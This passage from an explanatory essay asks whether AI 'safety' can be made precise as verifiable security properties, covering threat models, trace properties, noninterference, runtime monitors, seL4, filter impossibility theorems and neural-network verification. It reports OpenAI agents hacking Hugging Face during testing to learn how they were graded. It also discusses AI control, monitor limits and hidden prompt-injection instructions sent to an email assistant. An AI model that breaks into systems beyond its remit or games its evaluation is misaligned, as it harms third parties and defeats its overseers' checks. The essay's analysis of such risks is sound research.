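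Qi and colleagues worry that researchers and lawmakers may misunderstand each other. Researchers who campaign for "AI safety" rules may assume that the rules will include protection against attackers. Lawmakers used to fields such as nuclear energy, where negotiators have dealt with accidents and sabotage separately, may leave that protection out. Qi and colleagues therefore want any policy on AI risk to name both safety and security as objectives.

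A policy that named only security would have the opposite gap. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an opinion piece on the AI policy website of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), discusses incident reports, for which the OECD has been developing a common format. When security specialists read a report, they want to know how an attacker caused the event, how many people know the method and which other products share the flaw. If few people know the method, it may be better to keep quiet until engineers have fixed the flaw, but if attackers already know it, publicity does less damage and lets everyone else protect themselves.

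Those questions don't suit many AI incidents. In one of the piece's examples, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an uninvolved person. There was no attacker, so a form that required details of an attack would get in the way of more useful questions, such as who received the fine and how to cancel it. The piece compares such cases to a leaf of lettuce, which can kill somebody even if nobody attacked the food supply. It recommends one common form, with extra fields for incidents that do involve an attacker.

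A safety incident can later become a security problem, though. Once newspapers report the story of the shirt, anyone with a grudge can print a neighbour's number plate on a shirt and walk past the camera. The piece allows for this by asking for a clear way to reclassify a safety incident as a security incident.

Only one of the office manager's original worries, the stranger's hidden instruction, is plainly a matter of security. Confusing two customers and answering a complaint rudely are not security problems, and the employee's fraud is a doubtful case. Her remaining worry, that the assistant might do something nobody had asked for and carry on after someone had told it to stop, is harder to classify.

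### When the intruder is an AI agent

In 2026, AI agents entered other companies' systems while their developers were testing them. In the most prominent case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how differently two groups of experts understood these incidents.

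Safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, because the agents had pursued something their developer didn't want. They expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Security practitioners mostly thought AI companies had neglected basic protections, and saw the incidents as evidence about the companies more than about any new ability of the agents.

The definitions don't settle which of these readings is right. OpenAI didn't intend the break-in, which suggests a safety failure, but Hugging Face suffered what any security engineer would call an attack, with an asset, an intruder and a weakness. Applying the test of intention strictly would require deciding whether an AI agent can intend anything. The direction of harm is a clearer test, but it gives a different answer for each company. The incident was a safety failure for OpenAI, because its system harmed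 another company, and a security failure for Hugging Face, because the harm came from outside.

OpenAI can also treat its side of the problem as security by including its own agents among the possible attackers, an approach researchers call *AI control*. A threat model for an agent has to list what the agent can do, such as run programs or send messages, but it doesn't need a theory of why the agent would misbehave. This helps people who want to replace "safe" with checkable properties, because it lets them write requirements for a risk that otherwise seems to depend on what happens inside the machine.

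A company that has contained an agent still doesn't know why the agent tried to get out, or whether a more capable successor will try harder. Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents as mainly a security problem and would put extra money into control before alignment. They think known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that future agents will need better ones.

### Secure against whom, for how long, at what cost?

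"Secure" is imprecise unless the speaker specifies an attacker, though security engineers sometimes criticise "safe" as if their own word were exact. A combination lock on a bicycle will probably defeat a thief who has time to try only a hundred codes, but not one who has all night or brings bolt cutters.

The manager would therefore gain little by changing "safe" to "secure" in her contract. If a stranger got the invoices after four months of trying and with a former employee's help, she and the vendor could still disagree about whether the assistant should have withstood that attack.

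"Secure" shares the other faults of "safe". "AI security" can mean protecting an AI system from manipulation, stopping thieves from copying a developer's model, or using AI to attack or defend other computers. How much security is enough also depends on the context and on people's values. For example, few owners would buy a 200-euro lock for a 100-euro bicycle.

Security engineers have the better habit of expecting a serious claim to come with a threat model. A good threat model covers who the attacker is and how much time and money he has. Calling a system "secure" without a threat model is incomplete in the same way as calling it "safe" without naming the hazard and the tolerable risk.

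The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, turn this habit into a formal procedure. The vendor writes a document called a *security target*, which identifies the exact product and version, lists the threats the product should counter and sets out the protections it must provide. The document also states assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as honest administrators or a locked computer room. A laboratory then evaluates the product against the security target, and a certification body issues a certificate if the product passes.

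The standard has seven levels of assurance. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that it resists stronger attackers, so a product with modest security aims can earn a high level. In 2002, Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate against requirements for organisations that had non-hostile users and needed protection mainly from accidental or casual breaches. The certificate could be accurate and still give a buyer little reason to trust the product against determined criminals. Buyers have to read a product's security target to find out what its certificate covers.

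### Claims that nobody can refute

A product can also meet its security target and still let an attacker in. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains that observation can confirm that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. A break-in shows that the system was insecure, but if nobody has broken in, the system may be secure or the break-in may not have happened yet.

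No observation can refute the claim that a security measure is *necessary*, meaning that every system without it is insecure. Refuting it would require finding a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. However, one successful attack on a system that has the measure would refute the claim that the measure is *sufficient*.

Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble. There are only about 309 million such passwords, and a computer can try all of them quickly if nothing limits its guesses. His experience doesn't refute the advice that passwords must be longer, because somebody might guess his tomorrow.

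The list of supposedly necessary measures can therefore grow as new attacks appear, but no evidence can shorten it. It may eventually become impossible to follow. Herley cites a calculation about the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and random passwords of moderate strength would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of π.

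The email assistant's vendor might tell the manager that holding every attachment for a minute is essential for security. If she turned the delay off for a year and nothing happened, the vendor could reply that the right attacker hadn't come along. To make a claim she could check, the vendor would have to predict a visible difference under stated conditions. It could predict, for example, that hired testers who send planted attachments for a week will get at least one invoice out without the delay and none with it. Herley warns against elastic conditions such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because someone can always say they haven't been met.

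Herley's argument is about claims with no time limit, and a deadline removes much of the difficulty. The claim that somebody will break into an unprotected assistant within a year can turn out false. But a year without incidents is weaker evidence about security than about accidents. Records of wet-weather braking are a fair guide to next year's braking, but attackers learn from experience, so in this respect "secure" is harder to support with evidence than "safe". He thinks probabilities can still be useful if they take account of realistic limits on what attackers know and can spend.

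One way to make "secure" precise is to define it as meeting a list of goals, much as the Common Criteria do. Anyone can then check whether a system meets them. Herley objects that an attacker may cause a disaster by a method the list doesn't cover, even if the system meets every goal. People usually respond by adding another goal, which shows that they cared about avoiding the disaster rather than meeting the list. This is a serious problem for replacing "safe" entirely with verifiable security properties, because even security, the field with the best-developed habit of writing down its requirements, uses a broader aim to judge and correct them.

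### HAWK and the assumptions behind a proof

Another option is to prove that a bad outcome can't happen. Herley points out that any such proof starts from assumptions about what an attacker can do. If people underestimate the attacker, a successful attack reveals the mistake, as happened with HAWK in July 2026.

HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which let the recipient of a message check who sent it. Its designers wanted it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of the signature methods now in use. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK among the finalists that NIST, the American standards body, selected in May after 18 months of evaluation. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), HAWK's security depended on a problem about lattices,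 which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. An attacker would have to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen from different angles.

Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who didn't specialize in lattices. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

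Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, give the cost of recovering a secret key before and after the attack, measured in elementary computing steps:

| Version | Earlier estimate | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The attack on HAWK-512 takes about four trillion times less computation than previously estimated. It is still far from practical, since a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about ten million years. For HAWK-256, a smaller version, Straznickas and Weis recovered a key in a few hours on one server.

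The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. Léo Ducas, who helped develop it, said it was less secure than hoped but not completely broken. Anthropic estimates that HAWK would need keys twice as large to regain its former security, and Leiden University reports that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. So "HAWK-512 is insecure" is misleading if it means criminals can now forge signatures, but correct if it means the method falls short of the strength its designers specified.

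The original claim about HAWK was very precise, but it was wrong. Its precision helped people discover the error. Reviewers knew which number to challenge, and anyone with a server can run the attack on the smallest version. A claim that HAWK was "safe to use" would have been much harder to test. But the original number described the best attack found so far, and its precision was no evidence that a better attack didn't exist.

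A security claim can also fail when the attacker's powers change. HAWK's specification claimed that its signatures had further security properties besides being unforgeable by outsiders. Dao (2026) refuted that claim in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*. Several of these properties have to hold even when the attacker registers a public key he chose himself, but HAWK's verification procedure barely checked whether a key was valid. It is easy to overlook the assumption that everyone's key is normal.

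Nobody had deployed HAWK, but similar problems have since appeared in cryptography that people rely on. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that nobody has publicly identified the affected standards or said whether the findings break or only weaken them.

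The companies recommend moving to newer standards that use different mathematics. That advice is reasonable, but the newer standards also rest on assumptions. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said only days earlier that it was "somewhat less confident" in the long-term strength of the mathematics behind two of them, although it had found no practical way to break either. American officials now stress that organisations should be able to replace their cryptography quickly, as well as choose strong cryptography initially.

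Security claims about AI models rarely rest on even a mathematical problem, so some testers directly measure what an attack would cost. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price is more informative than the word "secure" if it comes with a date, because the price may fall as attackers get better models to help them.

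## What makes a security property verifiable

Estimates of how hard a system is to jailbreak depend on which attacks the testers tried, but checking a security property means reasoning about everything the system could do under any attack the threat model allows. Computer scientists begin with a *trace*, the sequence of events in one run of a system. In one trace, the email assistant might open a customer's email, look up her order and send her a reply.

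### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of traces, which we can think of as the acceptable runs. A system has property P when T ⊆ P, where T is the set of traces the system can produce. This means that every run it can produce is acceptable. For example, the claim that an assistant never deletes an email is false if any possible run includes a deletion, even if that run never happens. There are no borderline cases, because a trace is either in P or outside it.

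Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided properties into two classes that need different kinds of proof. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider later gave both terms exact definitions.

P is a safety property if every trace that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which nothing can repair the damage. If t[..i] means the first i events of trace t, the definition is:

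- If t ∉ P, then for some i, no trace that begins with t[..i] is in P.

"The assistant never deletes an email" is a safety property, because the first deletion violates it permanently. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a trace can still continue into a trace that satisfies it. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property, because even after ten years of silence a reply could still arrive.

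Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the assistant keeps each complaint open until it replies, and it does reply" combines the safety property that no complaint is closed before a reply with the liveness property that every complaint eventually gets one.

The formal definition of "safety" does not refer to harm, or to its probability or severity. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is first-come-first-served, where the "bad thing" is serving somebody out of turn. A ban on semicolons would also be a safety property. But "the smoke alarm eventually sounds" is a liveness property, even though it would be called safety in everyday usage.

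A system can satisfy simple prohibitions by doing nothing, but it can violate a safety property that sets a deadline. "Every customer gets a reply within a day" is a safety property because a missed deadline can't be undone, and an idle assistant violates it. The claim in the programming newsletter Computer Things that a system can satisfy all safety properties by doing nothing is therefore too broad.

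### Who may receive what

The office manager's first requirement might be that no message carries content to a recipient who isn't cleared for it. Let D(m) be the set of documents whose content message m carries, and let C(d) be the set of people cleared for document d. The *clearance property* is the set of traces t that meet this condition:

- For every event in t that sends a message m to a recipient r, and for every document d in D(m), r ∈ C(d).

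This is a property of single traces. It is also a safety property, because the first forbidden message violates it and nobody can unsend that message.

D(m) is the difficult part. A program can recognise a paragraph copied from a contract, but the assistant might paraphrase it, or just answer "yes" when somebody asks whether another customer pays less than 50 euros. A cautious designer can avoid judging the wording by assuming that every message carries the content of every document the assistant has opened so far in that run. Anyone with the trace can then work out D(m). The disadvantage is that once the assistant has opened one customer's contract, it can't write to any other customer until somebody restarts it with an empty memory.

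Someone also has to fill in C(d) correctly. If a clerk confuses two customers with similar names and files a contract under the wrong one, the assistant can send it to the wrong person without violating the property.

### Why one run is sometimes not enough

Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to send the last ten invoices to the company's accountant, and the assistant sends them. The accountant is cleared for invoices, so the clearance property holds. The trace doesn't show whether the stranger's email caused this, because an employee might have told the assistant to send the accountant the invoices every Friday. To find out, we would have to know what the assistant would have done if the email had said something else.

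*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced *noninterference*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after a sequence of commands w. Noninterference requires that, for every w and every u in the second group, deleting all the first group's commands from w leaves out(w, u) unchanged.

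For the assistant, it is more useful to change the stranger's text than to delete it. The manager's second requirement is that changing only text from strangers never changes who receives mail. Let recipients(t) be the list of addresses that receive mail in trace t. Let trusted(t) be everything that goes into the run except the strangers' words, which includes employees' instructions, the senders and arrival times of emails, and any random numbers the model uses to choose its words. The *recipient property* is then:

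- For all traces t and t′ in T, if trusted(t) = trusted(t′), then recipients(t) = recipients(t′).

Judging whether a run satisfies the recipient property requires considering another run, because a run in which the accountant gets the invoices is acceptable only if the assistant would have sent them anyway. The property therefore isn't a set of traces. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call a requirement on the whole set of possible runs a *hyperproperty*. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, each representing an allowed system.

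Limits on averages over all possible runs are also hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on mean response time, since one slow run may be acceptable if most runs are fast. A contract that allows one misdirected message in 10,000 across all runs is similar.

Some hyperproperties can fail when some of a program's possible runs are removed. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that they must not depend on the secret. If a programmer simplifies the program so that it always outputs the secret bit, it breaks the policy, even though it does nothing that the original couldn't do. Removing runs can never break a property of single traces. It also can't break the recipient property, which must hold for every pair of runs, because it only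 leaves fewer pairs to check.

Engineers can check many two-run requirements as one-run requirements by treating two copies of the system as one larger system, so that a single trace records what both copies do. For the assistant, both copies would get the same trusted inputs but different text from strangers, and the checker would compare the two copies' recipients whenever both had finished with an email. If one copy never finished, the checker couldn't make the comparison, so the designer would have to rule out that case separately.

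The recipient property also prohibits some useful behaviour. If a customer asks the assistant to copy in her solicitor, the assistant can't do it based on her email alone. It can't read a complaint and decide to forward it to the complaints department either. The company could allow such messages by having an employee approve them, since that approval would count as a trusted input.

### Harms that break neither property

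An assistant with both properties could still tell a customer that her order had shipped when it hadn't. It could send a cruel reply to a customer who had written about a death in the family, or never answer anyone. An employee could use it to write a fraudulent payment request to a colleague who was cleared to see everything in it. A stranger's hidden instruction could change the bank account number in a reply already going to a customer, who would then pay the stranger. This last case is clearly a security failure, even though the reply goes to the same recipient as before.

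The manager can add more properties. "The assistant sends nothing after an employee presses stop" is a safety property that addresses part of her worry about an assistant that keeps going when it should stop. "Every account number in an outgoing message matches the company's records" would prevent the payment to the stranger. Both are easy to write because the assistant's behaviour can be compared with something definite, but the company has no record that would show whether a reply is cruel.

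Goguen and Meseguer divide the work of verifying security into four stages: finding out what security a particular community needs, writing those needs as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. Anyone proposing to guarantee the safety of a whole AI system has to answer the much harder question of whether a requirement could be written that captures harm in general.

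### Proof, exploration and monitoring

Ordinary testing can't show that a property holds in every run of a complicated system. Lamport was concerned with programs that run at the same time. The steps of two such programs, each only 20 steps long, can be interleaved in about 138 billion orders. There are three main alternatives to testing.

The first is *proof*. In Lamport's introductory example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that can hold b of them, and a consumer takes them out. He proves that the number of messages in the buffer, n, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. The buffer starts empty. The producer adds a message only after finding that n < b, so n can't rise above b, and the consumer removes one only after finding that n > 0, so n can't fall below zero. A statement like this, which is true at the start and stays true after every step, is called an *invariant*.

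The two programs might interrupt each other, so Lamport also has to show that neither can invalidate the other's check. If the consumer acts between the producer's check and its next step, it only makes more room. With two producers, this part of the argument would fail, because both could find the last free place and then try to fill it. The proof works for a buffer of any size.

Another method is *exhaustive exploration*, or model checking. A program starts from the system's initial state, follows every possible step to new states, and continues until it finds no more. If it reaches a bad state, it can print the steps that led there, which helps engineers fix the fault. The number of states limits this method. A system with 30 independent on-off settings has more than a billion states, and each extra setting doubles the number.

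Engineers can also attach a *monitor*, which checks a system's actions as it runs and halts the system just before it breaks a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. For the clearance property, a monitor on the company's mail gateway would record which documents the assistant had opened and check each recipient's clearance against them. Monitors are attractive for AI systems because they work without any information about how the model generates text.

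Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has a record of the current run so far, but no information about the future or about other possible runs. It therefore can't enforce the recipient property exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule that implies it, such as "once the assistant has opened text from a stranger, it sends nothing for the rest of that run". Under this rule, the customer who wrote about her delivery would never get an answer. Designers of AI agents have since found less restrictive arrangements.

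A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. It can't ensure that every customer gets a reply within a day, because it can stop the assistant but can't stop time from passing. Schneider also warns that a monitor works only if the program can't tamper with it and if it covers every way of performing the restricted action. For example, a monitor that checks only email would miss an invoice number that the assistant put in the title of a calendar invitation.

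### seL4

The standard example of a large proof about real software is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine, so a single mistake in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 originally had 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written for one type of processor, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it. The first proof, completed in 2009, covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long.

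That proof showed that the code does only what its specification allows. Under the proof's assumptions, the kernel therefore never crashes, and attackers can't exploit common programming errors such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A slide from NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the work took place, lists these consequences but puts "secure" under "Not implied". Code can follow a specification that lets one program read another's secrets.

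The team then proved specific security properties, which *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes. *Integrity* means that a program can't change data without permission. *Authority confinement* limits the permissions a program can ever acquire. *Confidentiality*, which the team proved as a version of noninterference, means that a program can't read information without permission. The team also checked the machine code itself, so they no longer had to trust the software that translates C into it.

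| Task | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the C code meets its specification | 11 |
| Proving integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Proving confidentiality, including changes to the kernel | 3.4 |
| Checking the machine code | 2 |

Proving that the code was correct took about five times as long as writing it, not counting time spent on the tools. The security proofs took much less effort because the team could prove most of what they needed about the short specification and then carry the results over to the code. Students and other developers had found 16 defects in the C code by using the kernel, and the team found another 144 during verification.

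The team had to change the kernel to prove confidentiality. Its original scheduler, which decides what runs next, could let one program's activity affect when another ran, and this might reveal information to an observer. The team replaced it with a fixed rotation between groups of programs. The proof also requires the system to switch off almost all interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, so the software has to check each device repeatedly instead.

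Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs still assume that the hardware works as described and that the assembly code, the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches (small, fast memories) are correct. The security proofs also assume that devices can't write to memory without going through the processor. An overheating processor can therefore break the guarantee even if the proof contains no errors.

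For confidentiality, the most important thing the proof omits is time. One program can keep a shared cache busy or leave it alone, and another can detect the difference by timing its own work. The two can therefore exchange information that the kernel never handles. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the proof covers channels using data stored in the kernel, but not timing channels. The developers have tested ways to block timing channels and are working on proofs for them.

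The company could use seL4 to keep the email assistant and its monitor in separate compartments, which would protect the monitor from tampering, as Schneider requires. But the kernel does not represent invoices or customers, so somebody would still have to show that the monitor checks clearances correctly.

### Why there is no universal checker

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that, for any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no program can examine every other program and correctly report whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

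The usual argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose we had a perfect checker for "this program never emails the invoices to a stranger". We could take any program that sends no mail and add a final instruction that emails the invoices to a stranger. The new program would send them if the original program stopped, and not otherwise. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether any such program stops, which Turing's proof rules out, so a perfect checker can't exist.

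Permissions raise the same problem. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied systems with a table of who may do what to which file, and commands that change the table. They asked whether any sequence of commands could give someone a permission that the owner wanted to withhold. They called this the "safety" question, which gives the word another meaning. No method can answer it for every such system, because the commands can be arranged to imitate any computer program. But they showed that a method exists for systems where each command makes only one basic change to the table.

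These results rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but an engineer needs an answer about only one program and can write it to be easy to check. The seL4 team proved that every request to the kernel finishes, although no method can decide this for all programs. They also proved a limit on the permissions each program can gain, under policies that prevent separate groups of programs from passing permissions to each other. Both proofs were possible because the designers gave up some flexibility.

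A checker can also avoid contradicting Rice's theorem by sometimes returning "don't know". The engineer can then rewrite the program until it passes. This is harder with a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that were set by training and not chosen to make a proof easy. The assistant's designer can still put a small, checkable program between the model and the outgoing mail.

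### Why "harmless output" resists filtering

The clearance property is checkable partly because the monitor, unlike a filter that blocks harmful messages, doesn't have to interpret what the messages mean. Two sets of theorems suggest that such a filter can't always succeed.

*LLM Censorship* (David Glukhov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge an output by its meaning. It shows that if a model can write arbitrary computer programs, and whether an output is permissible depends on what the program does when run, then by Rice's theorem no filter can always tell permissible outputs from forbidden ones. It also shows that if a user and a model share a reversible way of disguising text, a filter without the key can't reliably recover the meaning. Finally, it argues that a user can combine several permissible outputs into a forbidden answer.

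The result based on Rice's theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. It covers programs of every length, but a real model's output has a maximum length, so in principle a finite table could list the correct verdict for every possible output. Nobody could build that table, and even a short program can be extremely hard to analyse. The argument about combining answers doesn't depend on Rice's theorem, because a filter could classify every message correctly and still miss the harm that comes from combining them.

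In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some models, no efficient filter with less computing power than the model can separate all harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that take a certain minimum time to solve however many computers work on them. They also identify a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is computationally infeasible, again under cryptographic assumptions. They conclude that filters outside a model, with no access to its internal workings, can't make it safe.

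The theorem about prompts proves that such models exist, but not that the company's assistant uses one. It also doesn't show how often a filter would fail in ordinary use, and its cryptographic assumption could turn out to be wrong, as HAWK's did. Still, a vendor who promises that a filter blocks every harmful prompt has to explain why these results don't apply.

The company could avoid judging new text by limiting the assistant to 50 replies that a lawyer had approved. A monitor could then easily check that every outgoing message was on the list. But that check wouldn't show whether a reply such as "Your order has shipped" was true, because that depends on what the warehouse has done.

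## Guarantees shown for models and for AI agents

A company that limits its model to a list of 50 approved replies gets a guarantee because the model has almost nothing left to decide. Researchers have also shown guarantees for AI systems that do more. Some of these guarantees cover the model itself, while others cover the ordinary software that controls what a model can read and do. The second kind can hold even if the model is easy to fool.

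### Local robustness and randomized smoothing

The best-known guarantee about models comes from image recognition. An attacker can often alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) now gives the wrong answer. *Local robustness* rules this out for one input at a time. A classifier g is locally robust at input x, within distance r, if it meets this condition:

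- For every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, g(x + δ) = g(x).

The threat model consists of the distance r and how it is measured. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. Another is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can make one large change or many small ones.

Nobody can test every altered copy of a photograph, and in 2019 the available proof methods couldn't handle networks large enough to recognise everyday objects in full-size pictures. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved a method that other researchers had recently proposed to get around this problem. The method builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify a picture, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer.

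Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that f gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change shorter than R can alter g's answer, where:

- R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Suppose σ = 0.5, and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "bicycle" and 10% "scooter". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, the attacker could change one value by 0.64 or 100 values by 0.064 each. Spread over all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, the same allowance is less than 0.002 each.

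The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues found the worst classifier that still labels 90% of the original cloud "bicycle". Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's shift. After a shift of length d, it labels a share Φ(1.28 − d/0.5) of the copies "bicycle", where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. The share is about 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64. They also proved that nobody can certify a radius larger than 0.64 from these probabilities alone.

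Engineers have to estimate pA and pB by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high probability, at a level they choose. It also applies only to g, so a company that certified g and then ran f by itself to save computing time would have no guarantee.

Larger radii also reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier tuned for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of pictures correctly, and its answer was both correct and certified at that radius for 49%. When Cohen and colleagues tuned it for a radius of 3, those figures fell to 44% and 12%.

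### What current verifiers can handle

Other tools try to verify a neural network without changing it. They calculate limits on each value the network can compute from any permitted input. If the limits on the final values rule out a wrong answer, this proves that the network answers correctly for every permitted input.

The limits are often too loose. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and part of a network computes x − x. A tool that tracks only ranges calculates that the result lies between −0.2 and 0.2, although it is always zero. Splitting the range of x in two and treating each half separately narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. The best tools calculate tighter limits to begin with, then split the problem wherever the limits are still too loose.

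*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools for verifying neural networks. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or about 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers created over two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

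Size is not always the main obstacle. The winner solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers set by training), although some of these problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. However, it proved only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. These transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, and the attacker could change each pixel value by only 1/255 of its range. The organisers had already removed the easiest cases from the transformer test, so the score makes transformers look somewhat harder to verify than they are.

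Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That is weak evidence that ACT is better, because the organisers had also removed most cases with a known counterexample, so a tool that wrongly reported a proof for every case would have done well too. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. A verifier's proof is only as reliable as the verifier, and Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

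Verification tools are still far from being able to handle large language models. The competition's language test used networks with about 4,000 parameters, which classify sentences after a language model has turned each one into 30 numbers. The tools verified only these small networks, not the language model that produced their inputs.

Checking every possible prompt is infeasible. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier without access to a model's workings would have to try them all in the worst case.

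Researchers therefore look at small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verifiers on GPT-2 one layer at a time because the tools "do not scale yet to the full model". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check on the next word predicted by all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's leading models. The check certified 40% of samples against changes of up to 0.002. Because the check relies on a safety factor that the researchers raised until they found no more false certificates, it is good evidence but not a proof.

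### Whether small changes are the hazard

Local robustness is an exact property, but it may not be the one people want. A self-driving car engineer worries about mud on a road sign, low sun, or a kind of sign missing from the training pictures. These can change thousands of pixels by large amounts, so they fall outside any radius a verifier can handle.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied real-world changes less than artificial ones. One test in the competition covers slanted handwriting, but a second network generates the slanted digits, so the guarantee extends only to slants that network can generate. Another test, intended for indoor robots, checks whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre.

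A model can also be robust without being right. A classifier that labels every picture "bicycle" is perfectly robust. Sometimes a small change should alter the answer, such as a change to one digit of a bank account number. For text, it is often unclear which changes should matter. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed 21% of the time. A verifier can't prove robustness in those cases because the model isn't robust, but the new prediction may be as good as the old one.

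Verification addresses the hazard more directly when a network's inputs are physical quantities. One set of networks in the competition advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, based on five numbers that describe the situation. The winning tool settled all 186 problems about them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. In another test, networks predict settings for an electricity grid, and the tools check whether any demand within a given range would lead to excessive violations of limits, such as the capacity of a power line. The winning tool proved 62 of the 69 properties in this test. Both kinds of result would be useful to an engineer, although the second test varies demand in ways that don't quite match physical laws.

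The company's email assistant is much less suited to this kind of guarantee. A stranger can send it any text, so a guarantee about small changes to a harmless email would cover few of the attacks they could try.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

A more useful guarantee for the assistant would hold no matter what the stranger writes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which aims for such a guarantee by limiting what a fooled model can do.

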